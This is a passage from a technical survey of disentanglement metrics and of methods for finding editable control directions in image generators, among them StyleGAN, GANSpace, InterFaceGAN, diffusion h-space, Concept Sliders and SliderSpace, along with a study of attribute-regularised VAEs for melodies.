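The teapot's horizontal viewing angle shows a weakness of completeness as a measure. Angles run in a circle, so a single ordinary number can't represent them without a jump. InfoGAN used three numbers for the angle, including one that behaved like its sine and another that behaved like its cosine. This lowered its completeness score, although a single number could hardly have represented the angle.

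Eastwood and Williams also withheld red teapots seen from above during training, then tested whether the probes could still predict those images' factors. With random forests, the VAE's error rose from 0.09 to 0.15 and InfoGAN's from 0.13 to 0.31, even though InfoGAN had the higher disentanglement score. They treated this test as a bonus rather than a core part of the evaluation, but it is the closest they came to testing whether separation is useful. Later papers nevertheless cite them for wider benefits. For example, *Towards a Unified Representation Evaluation Framework Beyond Downstream Tasks* cites them when stating that disentanglement can help downstream performance, retrieval and multimodal interaction. The teapot experiments included no retrieval task, no second kind of data and no prediction task other than recovering the five factors.

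### Two other scores, and where they disagree

The mutual information gap (MIG) of Chen and colleagues uses no probes. For each factor, it takes the mutual information between the factor and each number in the code, subtracts the second-highest value from the highest, and divides by the factor's entropy to give a result between 0 and 1. The score is the average over factors. Subtracting the second-highest value penalizes codes like the rotated one, in which two numbers hold equal amounts of information about each factor. It also penalizes codes that needlessly repeat the same information in several numbers. Continuous values usually have to be sorted into bins before the mutual information is calculated.

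Kim and Mnih base their score on interventions. They fix one factor, generate a batch of images in which all the others vary at random, encode the images, and find the number in the code that varied least relative to its usual spread. After many batches, they assign each number the factor that was fixed most often when that number varied least. The score reflects how often the assigned factor matches the fixed one. In the rotated disc code, the two numbers always tie, so the assigned factor is right half the time by chance.

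In the anchored code, fixing the size stops c₁ from varying at all. Fixing the position halves the variance of c₂ and leaves that of c₁ unchanged. The number that varies least therefore always reveals the fixed factor, and the anchored code gets full marks on a test that the aligned code also passes perfectly:

| Disc code | Disentanglement (DCI) | Completeness (DCI) | Mutual information gap | Least-variance vote |
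|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aligned: size, position | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Rotated: right edge, left edge | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.5 |
| Anchored: size, left edge | 0.41 | 0.51 | 0.50 | 1 |

Someone who wanted a slider for size would find the anchored code unsatisfactory, and only the last column would give no warning.

Julka, Wang and Granitzer (2024), in *Towards an Improved Metric for Evaluating Disentangled Representations*, built codes by hand to find cases where metrics disagree. One code packed two factors into a single number, and another spread a single factor over two numbers. Neither lost any information. The mutual information gap was 0.82 for the first code and 0.49 for the second, while DCI disentanglement was 0.57 and 1.00, and the least-variance vote was 0.67 and 1.00. The second code is clearly better for a person using sliders, because no slider changes two properties. The mutual information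 gap ranks the first code higher because it measures whether each factor has one dominant number, and doesn't directly measure what else that number holds.

The scores also disagree on trained models. When Julka and colleagues ranked 45 β-VAE and FactorVAE models trained on Shapes3D, the ranking by mutual information gap correlated negatively with nearly all the others. DCI also agreed poorly with most scores, though they suspect that its probes needed more tuning. They were arguing for their own new score, which did well in these tests, but the hand-built cases are simple enough to check and give good reason not to compare two models on one score alone.

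### Factors that depend on each other

All of these scores are easiest to interpret when the factors are independent, but many real factors are not. *Towards a Unified Representation Evaluation Framework Beyond Downstream Tasks* gives the example of a dog's breed and coat colour, which cannot be strictly separated in natural data.

Suppose a collection of dogs has two equally common breeds. One is usually black and the other usually golden, with one exception in ten for each. A code has one number that records the breed and another that records the colour, both without error. Because breed and colour are correlated, knowing the breed already gives 0.53 of the one bit needed to know the colour. The mutual information gap for colour is therefore 1 − 0.53 = 0.47, and the gap for breed is the same. If one dog in two were an exception, breed and colour would be independent and the same code would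 score 1. The low score is therefore due to the correlation in the collection, not a flaw in the code.

The intervention-based score has a similar problem. Pictures of a single breed hardly vary in colour, so the colour number may vary as little as the breed number.

Almudévar and Ortega (2024), in *Rethinking Disentanglement under Dependent Factors of Variation*, replace the one-to-one requirement with two questions about each number in the code. *Minimality* is the share of the information in a number that concerns its own factor. *Sufficiency* is the share of the information about a factor that a single number holds:

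minimality = I(Zⱼ; Yᵢ) / I(Zⱼ; X)  sufficiency = I(Yᵢ; Zⱼ) / I(Yᵢ; X)

Here X is the image, Yᵢ the factor and Zⱼ the number. An overall score is an average over numbers, each matched with its best factor, or over factors, each matched with its best number. Neither formula subtracts information that happens to be in another number as well, so the perfect dog code scores 1 on both. Minimality also falls if a number encodes irrelevant details such as the background, which the older scores mostly don't detect.

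Because of this tolerance, a number that encodes only the breed has a sufficiency of 0.53 for colour, and the figure would approach 1 as exceptions became rarer. Almudévar and Ortega intend this, since they argue that mixing two factors matters less when the factors nearly always go together. That is reasonable for predicting the colour of ordinary dogs. But an illustrator who wants a golden dog of the usually black breed needs to control colour separately from breed, which may not be possible even when the score is high.

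In tests with hand-built codes for four factors, minimality and sufficiency were the only measures that behaved as intended at every level of dependence. A second test used 36 encoders trained on each of three standard datasets, with a random forest predicting each factor from a single number in the encoder's output, using 1,000 examples. As the factors became more dependent, the correlation between sufficiency and the forest's accuracy stayed stable, while the correlation for the other scores dropped sharply. This is weaker support for sufficiency than it seems, because sufficiency more or less measures how well one number predicts a factor, so some of the agreement follows from its definition.

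Träuble and colleagues found a related problem in models they trained on correlated data. The models entangled the two correlated factors, but the standard scores showed no clear trend as the correlation was strengthened, because they averaged over all the factors. When the researchers scored only the two correlated factors, DCI tracked the entanglement and the other scores showed weak trends or none.

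Correlation between factors can also inflate a score. The mean correlation coefficient (MCC), common in identifiability papers, pairs each number in a code with one factor and averages the correlations within the pairs. A disc code with the numbers s + p/2 and p + s/2 mixes size (s) and position (p) in both numbers. Its MCC is 0.89 when size and position are independent and 0.98 when their correlation is 0.8. Joshi, Saulus and colleagues (2026) prove in *Who Guards the Guardians?* that the MCC of a mixed code approaches 1 as the correlation between the factors approaches 1. For correlated factors they recommend R², the share of a factor's variation that a probe explains. R² is robust to this correlation, but a linear probe explains all the variation from either the aligned code or the rotated one, so R² does not distinguish them.

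### Changing one factor while predicting another

Most of this work uses small models trained on artificial scenes. In *Towards a Unified Representation Evaluation Framework Beyond Downstream Tasks* (2025), Christos Plachouras and colleagues set out to measure separation in large pretrained models and natural data. They tested image models trained in several ways, including SimCLR, DINO, CLIP and networks trained on labelled photographs, and eight speech models, including Whisper and HuBERT. These models turn an input into a code but do not generate anything from it, so the study covers reading factors from the code but not controlling them.

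The models stayed frozen, and Plachouras and colleagues trained small probes on their codes. For images, the factors were average hue, saturation and brightness, on photographs from the ImageNet collection. For speech, the main factor was the number of words per second in recordings of people reading aloud. Software can change such properties by a known amount, which makes four tests possible:

- *Informativeness*: how well a probe predicts the factor from the code.
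- *Equivariance*: whether a probe can tell from the codes before and after a change how large the change was, and whether it can predict the new code from the old one.
- *Invariance*: how similar the code stays when the input undergoes a change such as image compression or added echo.
- *Disentanglement*: how much worse a probe for one factor becomes when the software changes another.

In the last test, for instance, a probe learns to predict saturation. The experimenters then make the images brighter or darker and measure how much the probe's error rises. If the model separates saturation from brightness, the error should barely rise.

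Informativeness depended a good deal on the probe. Probes with hidden layers did better than single-layer ones for all three colour factors, and the gap was widest for the vision transformers trained on labels, which suggests that these models encode colour nonlinearly. SimCLR did best on brightness and poorly on hue and saturation. It learns to treat altered copies of a picture as the same, and the alterations include random colour changes, so training may lead it to discard some colour information. Among the speech models, Whisper's codes best predicted speech rate, followed by HuBERT's and UniSpeech's.

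The other tests did not fully reproduce this ranking. Speech models whose codes predicted speech rate well tended to do worse when a probe had to predict the new code after a change. Wav2Vec 2.0 registered changes in pitch poorly but registered changes in speed and added noise well. Echo shifted HuBERT's codes more than Whisper's. Image models trained on labels or to fill in hidden parts of a picture were less stable under image compression than those trained to match altered copies.

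The published disentanglement results cover only images. DINO disentangled hue, saturation and brightness consistently well, while the supervised vision transformers and I-JEPA, which learns by predicting the codes of missing parts of a picture, did poorly on most pairs of factors. Plachouras and colleagues conclude that models with similar performance on tasks can organise the same information quite differently. Their direct evidence on performance is the error in predicting simple factors, so the conclusion is better supported for colour and speech rate than for tasks such as recognising objects.

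SimCLR also showed that one factor can interfere with another without the reverse being true. Changing the pictures' brightness made the saturation probe much less accurate, but changing their saturation hardly affected the brightness probe. A single score for their separation would average a good result with a bad one. A search for vivid pictures would be less reliable for dark ones, whereas a search by brightness could ignore saturation.

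Some of these failures may come from the pictures rather than the models. As a photograph loses saturation it approaches grey, which has no hue, so any model must eventually fail to predict hue. The supervised vision transformers and SimCLR did predict hue less accurately as saturation fell. Strong changes may also produce pictures unlike those the probe was trained on, which would raise its error even if the code kept the factors separate.

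The test can also pass a code whose dimensions would make poor sliders. A probe can recover size from the rotated disc code wherever the disc lies, so that code would appear perfectly disentangled. Smaller probes can do less unmixing, but even a linear probe can undo a rotation. Plachouras and colleagues call the method practical but indirect.

The study describes its factors as toy examples. Hue, saturation and brightness can be calculated from the pixels with a formula, and speech rate from a transcript and its timing. The study leaves open whether the same models can separate a speaker's mood from their accent, or a person's expression from the lighting.

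### Scores that need known factors

DCI, the mutual information gap, minimality, sufficiency and MCC all compare a code with recorded factor values. The least-variance vote also needs images in which one factor stays fixed while the others vary, and producing them usually takes a renderer. None of these metrics can be computed on an ordinary collection of photographs or songs unless someone labels it first. Plachouras and colleagues avoid hand labelling only by choosing factors that software can calculate and change.

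*GDLAM* (2026), a paper on learning codes for robot actions, describes its versions of the mutual information gap, DCI and modularity as "label-free", which can mislead. The calculation does not use information about which part of the code is meant for which factor, but it does compare the code with seven known factors, six for the movement of the robot's hand and one for its gripper. Such values are easy to obtain for robot actions but not for most data. Julka and colleagues list the lack of good unsupervised scores among the main obstacles to evaluating models on real data.

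Even with labels, a small sample can give a high score to a code unrelated to the factors. Joshi and colleagues scored random codes and got an MCC of 0.83 when a code had half as many numbers as there were labelled examples. With many numbers and few examples, some number will correlate with each factor by luck. This is a risk for language models, whose codes may have 4,096 numbers and whose evaluators may have only a few hundred labelled examples. Extra numbers also raised DCI scores. For codes that mixed every factor into every number, disentanglement rose from about 0.42 to 0.80 as the code grew from 1.5 to 10 times as many numbers as there were factors. Joshi and colleagues advise reporting the score of a random code of the same size alongside the real code's score.

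Joshi and colleagues constructed their codes instead of training them, so it is unclear how often such failures occur in practice. But their checks are easy to run and would apply to any of the scores above. Scores computed on a generator's output, such as selectivity, and tests with human users measure controls more directly, but they too need a way to tell which property has changed.

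## Finding control directions in a trained image generator

Few research groups can afford to retrain a large image generator with a disentanglement penalty or labelled factors. Other researchers therefore leave the trained model unchanged and look for directions along which its output changes in one recognisable way. This work began with GANs and then moved on to diffusion models and the closely related flow models, which learn a velocity that carries noise towards an image.

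### StyleGAN and its intermediate space

In an ordinary GAN, the generator turns a list of independent, normally distributed numbers, z, directly into an image. *A Style-Based Generator Architecture for Generative Adversarial Networks* (Karras, Laine and Aila, 2018) introduced StyleGAN, which adds a mapping network that first converts the 512 numbers of z into another 512 numbers, w. Each layer of the generator then uses w to set the strength of its channels, which are grids of values that each show where one learned pattern occurs in the image. The space of z codes is called Z, and the space of w codes is called W.

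Karras and colleagues use an example to explain why W is less entangled than Z. Suppose a collection of portraits includes no long-haired men. The designers fix the density of Z in advance as a bell curve, which has no gaps, and every code in Z must produce a plausible portrait. The directions for hair length and masculinity therefore have to bend so that no code in Z corresponds to the missing combination. The density of W depends on the mapping network, which can leave a gap where long-haired men would be and keep both directions fairly straight. The training objective doesn't require this, but Karras and colleagues argue that it happens anyway because realistic images should be easier to generate from a less entangled code.

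They checked the claim with two measures that need no encoder and no list of factors. *Perceptual path length* in effect adds up how much the image changes over many tiny steps from one code to another, according to a network fitted to human judgments of similarity. A long path means features come and go along the way. *Linear separability* measures how well a flat boundary divides the codes of faces with an attribute, such as a smile, from the codes of faces without it. Lower is better on both. The path length was 412 in the Z of an ordinary generator and 234 in the W of the finished StyleGAN, and the separability scores were 10.8 and 3.8. Adding a mapping network to the ordinary generator gave it a W that scored 6.5 on separability, but the score for its Z rose from 10.8 to 170. The advantage therefore applies only to edits made in W.

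Each layer receives its own copy of the code w, so a user can change it for some layers and not others. In portraits, the coarsest layers control pose, face shape and glasses. The middle layers control smaller facial features and whether the eyes are open, and the finest layers mainly control colour.

### Searching a GAN's codes

Härkönen, Hertzmann and colleagues (2020), in *GANSpace*, looked for directions in W without any labels. They drew a million random z codes, computed w for each and applied PCA to the results. PCA finds the direction along which the codes vary most, then the perpendicular direction that accounts for most of the remaining variation, and so on. With these directions as the columns of a matrix V, the edit is

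w′ = w + Vx

Each entry of x is one slider, which starts at zero. The calculation took about two minutes on a desktop computer. A person then has to move the sliders, look at the pictures and name the changes. For BigGAN, which has no W, GANSpace applies PCA to the activations of an early layer and then uses regression to find the matching directions U in the input, so that z′ = z + Ux.

The leading components controlled recognisable features of the image. In a model of cats, fixing the first eight coordinates and randomising the other 504 kept the pose and camera angle roughly constant while the cat and the background changed. Fixing eight random directions instead had no distinctive effect. A single component could still change more than one feature. In a model of faces, one of the largest turned the head and also changed the apparent gender, but applying it only to the first three layers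 gave a purer rotation.

Other attributes still changed together when edits were restricted to certain layers. Making a car sportier also placed it on an open road, plausibly because marketing photographs show sports cars that way. Some edits worked only on some pictures, such as the wrinkle slider, which aged adults but barely changed a child's face. Palaev, Lukmanov and Khan (2023), in *Exploring Semantic Variations in GAN Latent Spaces via Matrix Factorization*, also found that GANSpace directions can be highly entangled, and got better-separated edits by using ICA instead of PCA.

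A user who already knows which attribute to change can start from labels. Shen, Gu and colleagues (2019), in *Interpreting the Latent Space of GANs for Semantic Face Editing*, did this with a method they called InterFaceGAN. They generated 500,000 faces and had a separate network score each one for an attribute such as age. They kept the 10,000 highest-scoring and 10,000 lowest-scoring faces and trained a linear classifier on 70% of their codes. The classifier's boundary is a flat surface through the latent space. The unit vector n at right angles to it, called its normal, is the direction of the edit:

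z′ = z + αn

Here α is the slider value. The boundaries correctly classified at least 95% of the held-out extreme faces and between 75% and 90% of random ones. When a large α moved a code beyond a distance of about five from the boundary, the face no longer looked like the same person. A random code has less than a one-in-a-million chance of lying that far out, so the generator had practically no training there.

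The normals for different attributes were often not perpendicular. In a face model, the cosine of the angle between the directions for age and for male gender was 0.49, so ageing a face tended to make it more masculine. Shen and colleagues removed the unwanted part by projection. If n₁ is the direction for the wanted attribute and n₂ the direction for the one to hold fixed, the new direction is

n₁ − (n₁ᵀn₂)n₂

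If the attribute scores change linearly with the code, moving along this direction leaves the second score unchanged. When the cosine between the two original directions is 0.49, each step has 76% of its former effect on age.

A classifier's normal can make a poor slider, as in the anchored disc code (size c₁ and left edge c₂). The normal of a classifier that separates large discs from small ones is (1, 0), and moving along it also shifts the centre. Position equals c₁ + c₂, so its normal is (1, 1)/√2. Projecting this normal out of the size direction leaves (½, −½). One step along the new direction raises the average radius from 40 to 45 pixels and keeps the centre at pixel 128.

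Projection worked in the Z space of the face models but failed in StyleGAN's W space. In W, moving along the age direction also added glasses. The age direction was already almost perpendicular to the glasses direction, so projection barely changed it. Shen and colleagues suggest that W sometimes stores attributes that occur together in the training data as one coupled style.

Finding directions for position and size requires no classifier, because software can move or enlarge an object in a picture. Plumerault, Le Borgne and Hudelot (2020), in *Controlling Generative Models with Continuous Factors of Variations*, shifted a generated image slightly, searched for a code that reproduced the shifted image, and repeated this in small steps. From many such sequences of codes, they estimated one unit direction u. The edit z′ = z − (zᵀu)u + tu then sets the coordinate along u to a chosen value t.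 With BigGAN, this controlled the position and size of objects fairly precisely in ten categories of photographs. The method works only for changes that software can imitate and the generator can produce, so they discarded the tenth of the codes that reproduced the altered images worst.

### Single channels in StyleGAN

Wu, Lischinski and Shechtman (2020), in *StyleSpace Analysis*, went one step further into StyleGAN2, an improved version of the model. Between W and the image, each layer converts w into one strength per channel. These strengths form a space S of 9,088 numbers, of which 6,048 act on the channels that build up the picture and the rest on its colours. The edit changes one number and leaves the others alone:

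sᵤ′ = sᵤ + α, for a single channel u

Wu and colleagues used automatic classifiers for portrait attributes to compute DCI scores for Z, W and S on generated faces. Disentanglement was 0.31 for Z, 0.54 for W and 0.75 for S, and completeness was 0.21, 0.57 and 0.87. Changing one number of w affects every channel in the layers that receive it, while changing one number of s affects a single channel.

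To find the channel for a chosen attribute, a user supplies 10 to 30 examples. For each channel, the method measures how many standard deviations each example lies from the average of all generated images. It then divides the mean of these differences by their spread and ranks the channels by the size of the result. A channel ranks high if the examples all deviate in the same way. In a test on 26 attributes, with 1,000 examples of each, 16 had at least one channel that controlled them, and for 14 of those, a controlling channel ranked first. Grey hair had exactly one such channel. The other ten attributes, including "young", "chubby" and "high cheekbones", had none.

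Wu and colleagues also tested control by editing faces to strengthen an attribute until its classifier score had risen by a set amount, then measuring how much the scores for the other attributes had moved. This measures selectivity, meaning how much a control changes its intended property compared with others. For gender, grey hair and lipstick, single channels disturbed the other attributes less than GANSpace or InterFaceGAN directions did at every strength tested. The measure covers only attributes that have classifiers, so it would miss a change in the background.

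Editing a real photograph starts with finding a code from which the generator can reproduce it. Searching in S gave the most accurate copies, but edits to these codes looked unnatural. Searching in W gave less accurate copies that could be edited well.

### The bottleneck of a diffusion model

A diffusion model has no small code like w. Kwon, Jeong and Uh proposed in 2022 to edit the network's activations instead. Many diffusion models use a U-Net, a network that shrinks the noisy image in stages to a small grid and then enlarges it again. Kwon and colleagues used the activations at the narrowest point, which they called h-space. At each step t they add a change to these activations:

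h̃ₜ = hₜ + Δhₜ

The network's output is ε, its prediction of the noise in the current image xₜ. The sampler uses ε twice, once to estimate the finished picture and once to restore the right amount of noise for the next step:

Pₜ = (xₜ − √(1 − ᾱₜ) ε)/√ᾱₜ  Dₜ = √(1 − ᾱₜ₋₁) ε

Here ᾱₜ measures how much of the picture remains at step t, from almost 0 in pure noise to 1 in a finished image. Kwon and colleagues use the edited activations for P and the original ones for D:

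xₜ₋₁ = √ᾱₜ₋₁ · Pₜ(h̃ₜ) + Dₜ(hₜ)

This asymmetry keeps the edit from mostly cancelling itself out. Suppose ᾱ rises from 0.50 to 0.55 in one step, and an edit changes the predicted noise by δ. Applying the edit to P changes its term by −0.74δ, and applying it to D changes its term by +0.67δ. If the edit went into both, only −0.07δ would remain, about a tenth of the effect of editing one alone. In the full schedule described in *GeoNaviDiff* (2026), the sampler applies the edit during the early steps, continues without it, and adds fresh random noise in the last steps.

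The asymmetric rule needs two passes through the network at each step. *Discovering Interpretable Directions in the Semantic Latent Space of Diffusion Models* (2023) reports very similar edits from a simpler method that uses the changed activations in both terms, with a larger change. This fits the arithmetic above, where the ordinary rule weakens the edit without reversing it.

Kwon and colleagues learn the change Δh from a pair of text prompts, one for the original and one for the target. *CASL* (2026) reimplemented the method as a baseline, training a small network on 100 images to learn Δh. Other work, such as *Unsupervised Discovery of Interpretable Directions in h-space of Pre-trained Diffusion Models* (2023), searches h-space without prompts. *Through Van Gogh's Eyes* (2026) still uses h-space to steer the style of new images, and reports that the h-space activations of paintings by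 different artists form separate clusters at every noise level tested. But several recent image models use transformers, which lack the narrow middle layer that h-space comes from, so methods that change the weights now apply more widely.

### Concept Sliders

Gandikota, Materzyńska and colleagues (2023), in *Concept Sliders*, look for a direction in the model's weights. They use low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which leaves the original weights W₀ of a layer frozen and adds a small trained change:

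W = W₀ + αBA

B is a tall, narrow matrix and A is a short, wide one, so together they hold few numbers. For a layer with 1,000 inputs and 1,000 outputs, a rank-4 change takes 8,000 numbers instead of a million. The slider value is α, and the model is unchanged at α = 0. A larger α strengthens the edit, and a negative α reverses it.

Training needs only a few prompts. One names the target concept cₜ, such as "person", and two others name opposite attributes c₊ and c₋, such as "old person" and "young person". The aim is to make images of the target concept more probable in proportion to how much better they fit c₊ than c₋:

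P*(X|cₜ) ∝ P(X|cₜ) · (P(c₊|X)/P(c₋|X))^η

Here X is an image and η sets the strength of the shift during training. In a diffusion model, the predicted noise corresponds to the gradient of the log probability. Taking logarithms and applying Bayes' rule therefore turns the aim into a sum of noise predictions:

ε*(X, cₜ, t) = ε(X, cₜ, t) + η[ε(X, c₊, t) − ε(X, c₋, t)]

The original model computes the right-hand side. Training then adjusts A and B until the model with the slider attached predicts the same noise from the prompt "person" alone. After training, the slider no longer needs the opposing prompts, and it works on related prompts such as "doctor" or "barista".

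A slider built from one pair of prompts can change properties it shouldn't. For example, if the model associates old age with one ethnic group, the age slider will also change ethnicity. Gandikota and colleagues therefore add a list of properties to preserve and sum the difference over all of them. For age, the list contains the names of ethnic groups, and each term compares an old and a young person of the same group. The group appears on both sides of the subtraction, so most of its effect cancels. This doesn't protect properties missing from the list.

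The slider takes effect only after the first generation steps, in which the original model runs alone and fixes the layout. On Stable Diffusion XL, Gandikota and colleagues compared their sliders with Prompt-to-Prompt, which edits an image by changing the prompt while reusing parts of the network's attention. The age slider raised the match between image and target text by 3.93 points, compared with 1.10 for Prompt-to-Prompt, and its images differed less from the originals (0.06 against 0.15 on a perceptual distance). For rust, the gains were nearly equal, at 7.60 for the slider and 7.67 for Prompt-to-Prompt, but the slider again changed the image less (0.09 against 0.25). The comparison used a single strength for each slider, so it did not test intermediate strengths. The slider multiplies weights, and a network's output is not proportional to its weights, so equal steps of α can produce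 uneven changes. *SliderEdit++* (Zarei, Nag and colleagues, 2026) found this with editing sliders of this kind.

For properties that are hard to describe in words, Gandikota and colleagues use pairs of before-and-after pictures. They train the model to reproduce the "before" picture with the weight change subtracted and the "after" picture with it added. A slider trained on pairs with small and large eyes increased average eye area 2.75 times, close to the 2.84 times in the training pairs. They used the same method to turn edits from single StyleGAN channels into sliders for a diffusion model. *FreeSliders* (2025) describes a successor that needs no training and also works for sound and video.

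### SliderSpace

Concept Sliders require a user to say what should change. *SliderSpace* (Gandikota, Wu and colleagues, 2025) instead starts from one prompt, such as "picture of a monster", and searches for the ways the model's pictures of it vary.

1. The model generates about 5,000 images from the prompt with different random seeds. At each denoising step, the method records the estimate of the finished picture, Pₜ in the notation above.
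2. CLIP, a model trained to give pictures and their captions similar codes, converts every estimate into a code φ. PCA on these codes yields perpendicular directions v₁, v₂ and so on, in order of variance.
3. For each direction, the method trains one low-rank weight change. If Δφᵢ is the difference between the CLIP codes of an image with slider i and without it, training minimises the sum over all sliders of 1 − cos(Δφᵢ, vᵢ).
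4. A person or a language model looks at the effect of each finished slider and gives it a name.

The loss pulls each slider towards its own direction but has no term that compares two sliders, so they stay distinct only if each comes close to its target. In the worst case, two sliders whose effects each have a cosine of 0.8 with their targets could have a cosine of 0.96 with each other, making them almost duplicates.

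SliderSpace found 64 directions in under two hours on one graphics processor, using a distilled version of Stable Diffusion XL that needs only four denoising steps. In one experiment, Gandikota and colleagues used the prompt "artwork in the style of a famous artist" and generated pictures with three of the 64 directions switched on at random. They compared these with pictures made from the names of 4,388 artists whom the model can imitate, a list that enthusiasts had compiled by hand. They measured similarity by Fréchet inception distance (FID), which is lower when two sets of images are more alike. The SliderSpace pictures were closer to the artist-name pictures than those made with 64 hand-chosen Concept Sliders, a list of styles from a language model, or a generic prompt. Ten SliderSpace directions matched the 64 Concept Sliders, and there was little further gain beyond about 40.

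Distilled models tend to produce similar images for the same prompt, and the sliders can restore some of the variety. On a standard set of 30,000 captions, sliders trained on a broad mixture of prompts reduced the distance between the distilled model's images and real photographs from 15.52 to 12.12, compared with 11.72 for the full model. People comparing grids of images judged those from SliderSpace more diverse than the distilled model's in 72% of cases, and more diverse than those made with real artists' names in 54%.

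All these results concern the variety of pictures that random combinations of sliders produce, so a set of sliders that each changed three properties at once could do equally well. The evidence that single sliders have one recognisable effect comes mainly from example images.

Gandikota and colleagues tested the sliders more directly with two ablations, each removing part of the method. Without the term that ties each slider to its own direction, many sliders were redundant or meaningless. When PCA used the model's own output instead of CLIP codes, the sliders changed colour, texture and shape more than content. With FaceNet, a face-recognition network, the method found finer facial directions. Much of what the method can find therefore depends on the choice of encoder.

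### Naming a direction before or after finding it

InterFaceGAN, Concept Sliders and the prompt-based edits in h-space all begin with a name or an example. *ELROND* (2026) points out that such methods can't discover variations nobody had thought of. In StyleSpace, for example, Wu and colleagues found separate channels for ear visibility, ear shape and earrings by looking for channels that always affected the same region of the face. A standard list of portrait attributes would not have led them to all three. A name may also cover several changes, as "young" probably does, and a direction learned from a classifier or a prompt includes whatever usually accompanies that word.

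GANSpace and SliderSpace can find properties that no one has named in advance, but they rank directions by variance and so tend to miss rare properties. Suppose that having glasses moves a face's code by a fixed distance d. If a share q of faces have glasses, this adds q(1 − q)d² to the variance. That is 0.25d² when half the faces have glasses and about 0.01d² when one in a hundred does, so a rare attribute can rank low even if it changes the picture a lot. SliderSpace can also find only variation that appears in its samples, so Gandikota and colleagues sometimes drew samples from the full model or from prompts expanded by a language model.

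A direction with a large variance may also combine several factors. When the discs' size and position have a correlation of 0.8, PCA converts the aligned code into the rotated one. The first principal component, b₁, changes both factors and accounts for 90% of the variance. If size and position are independent and equally variable, every direction has the same variance, and the components PCA returns depend on chance variation in the sample. PCA recovers size and position separately only if they are uncorrelated and one varies more than the other.

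Independent components can still mix factors, as in the rotated disc code. Härkönen and colleagues measured the mutual information between pairs of PCA coordinates in StyleGAN2's W and found at most 0.3 bits, while each coordinate had an entropy of 7 to 9 bits. Yet varying one of these nearly independent coordinates both turned the head and changed the apparent gender.

A name added afterwards can be wrong. In SliderSpace, the language model Claude 3.5 Sonnet labelled one slider for the prompt "scientist" as "Black Lab Technician", although the pictures did not clearly show a technician rather than a scientist. Classifiers can be used to choose the names, but *RankT2I* (2026) notes that this may limit the search to attributes for which a classifier exists. Names can also be wrong for the features found by sparse autoencoders, networks that rewrite a model's activations as a few active features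 from a large dictionary, because someone has to name those features too.

Turan, Siozopoulos and colleagues (2026), in *Unfolding Generative Flows with Koopman Operators*, measured how well discovered directions match their names. They trained an encoder for a flow model that generates small portraits, so that a single matrix in a space of about 1,000 dimensions describes the whole path from noise to image. The matrix splits into modes, which serve as candidate directions. For each mode and word, they checked whether moving along the mode raised or lowered a test image's CLIP similarity to the word, scored a rise as 1 and a fall as −1, and averaged over the images. The best mode for "glasses" scored 0.97, meaning similarity rose in about 98% of images, and the best for "brown hair" scored 0.94. The best modes for "smile" and "young" scored only 0.52 and 0.45, so they lowered the similarity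 in roughly a quarter of images.

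## Why a readable feature may fail as a control

A direction that predicts a factor perfectly can still control it poorly, as in the anchored disc code. The probe for position adds the size c₁ and the left edge c₂, so a step along its direction both moves and enlarges the disc. Changing c₂ alone moves the disc without resizing it.

The generator in this example responds exactly to its code, so choosing a better direction solves the problem. A trained generator may also fail to respond to a change in its code, or respond erratically. An accurate probe does not rule this out, because probing involves only the encoder.

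### The melody experiment

Pati and Lerch used two-bar melodies because software can check the attributes of each generated melody. The melodies vary in nine attributes: the tonic (the home note), the octave, the scale, the rhythm of each bar, and the direction of each of four broken chords. Three supervised methods added a penalty to a VAE's training objective to tie individual numbers in its code to individual attributes. The I-VAE trains a linear classifier to predict each attribute's value from its number. The S2-VAE pushes the number to match the attribute's value, rescaled to lie between 0 and 1. The attribute-regularised VAE (AR-VAE) penalizes the number only for ordering melodies differently from the attribute.

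Pati and Lerch (2020), in *Attribute-based Regularization of Latent Spaces for Variational Auto-Encoders*, had introduced the AR-VAE for continuous properties, such as the thickness of a handwritten digit. For every pair of examples i and j in a training batch, it compares the difference in the attribute a with the difference in the reserved number z. The penalty is the average over all pairs of

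| tanh(δ(zᵢ − zⱼ)) − sgn(aᵢ − aⱼ) |

The sign function sgn gives 1 if example i has more of the attribute than the other example in the pair and −1 if it has less, and tanh squeezes the difference between their codes into the range from −1 to 1. Suppose one disc has a radius of 50 pixels and another 40, and the reserved number is 0.5 higher for the larger disc. With δ = 1, the pair contributes 0.54 to the average. If the codes were reversed, it would contribute 1.46. With δ = 10, the correctly ordered pair would contribute almost nothing. Minimising the penalty therefore produces a monotone relationship between the attribute and the number. Only the order of the attribute values matters, so any program or annotator can supply them.

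In the 2020 tests, the AR-VAE gave good control over most attributes of handwritten digits and folk melodies. A digit classifier recognised the original digit much more often after edits with the AR-VAE than after edits with a β-VAE. Control was weaker for attributes that tend to occur together. In the folk melodies, rhythmic complexity and notes per bar had a correlation of about 0.89, and raising the value for complexity did not reliably make the rhythm more complex.

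All three methods' penalties depend on the codes and the labels but not on the decoder's output, so they train only the encoder. The decoder learns to rebuild melodies from the encoder's codes with a little noise added, and training never tests its output on codes that a user has altered.

In the 2021 comparison, all three supervised methods beat a β-VAE on the mutual information gap and two similar scores, with no major differences among them. They also rebuilt melodies with more than 90% accuracy. To test control, Pati and Lerch took 1,024 test melodies and moved one reserved number at a time through six values within its range on real melodies. They then decoded each altered code and counted how often each attribute changed. Ideally, only the attribute tied to that number would change.

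The β-VAE changed several attributes at once. The I-VAE and S2-VAE came closer to the ideal, and the AR-VAE did worse than both despite its similar separation scores. Only the AR-VAE had a scale slider with no effect. The S2-VAE produced a smooth progression of rhythms, but its scale changed when an unreserved number moved. The I-VAE's penalty does not account for order, so the slider for the third chord changed its direction from up to down, while the slider for the fourth changed its direction from down to up. The S2-VAE had the fewest holes in its latent space, with valid attribute values in 54% of randomly decoded melodies, against 45% for the I-VAE and 24% for the AR-VAE.

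The methods' ranking may not carry over to other data. The AR-VAE was at a disadvantage because scale has three values with no natural order. The broader result is harder to dismiss, since methods with similar separation scores gave clearly different control on the same melodies.

### Sparse autoencoders in image generators

Large image generators have no reserved numbers, and the activations in any layer mix many properties. A sparse autoencoder can separate them without labels. For a diffusion model, its input x is the list of activations at one position in the image. It encodes x as a much longer list z and rebuilds it:

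z = TopK(W(x − b))  x̂ = b + Σᵢ zᵢdᵢ

TopK keeps the k largest entries and sets the rest to zero. Each entry of z is a feature, and dᵢ is its decoder direction. Training adjusts the matrix W, the offset b and the directions dᵢ to minimise the squared difference between x and x̂. Olson, Hinck and colleagues (2025) explain in *Probing the Representational Power of Sparse Autoencoders in Vision Models* that some versions replace TopK with a penalty on the sum of the entries. They steer images by applying sparse autoencoders to the encoded prompt, as do Kamenetsky, Dorfman and colleagues (2025) in *SAEdit*.

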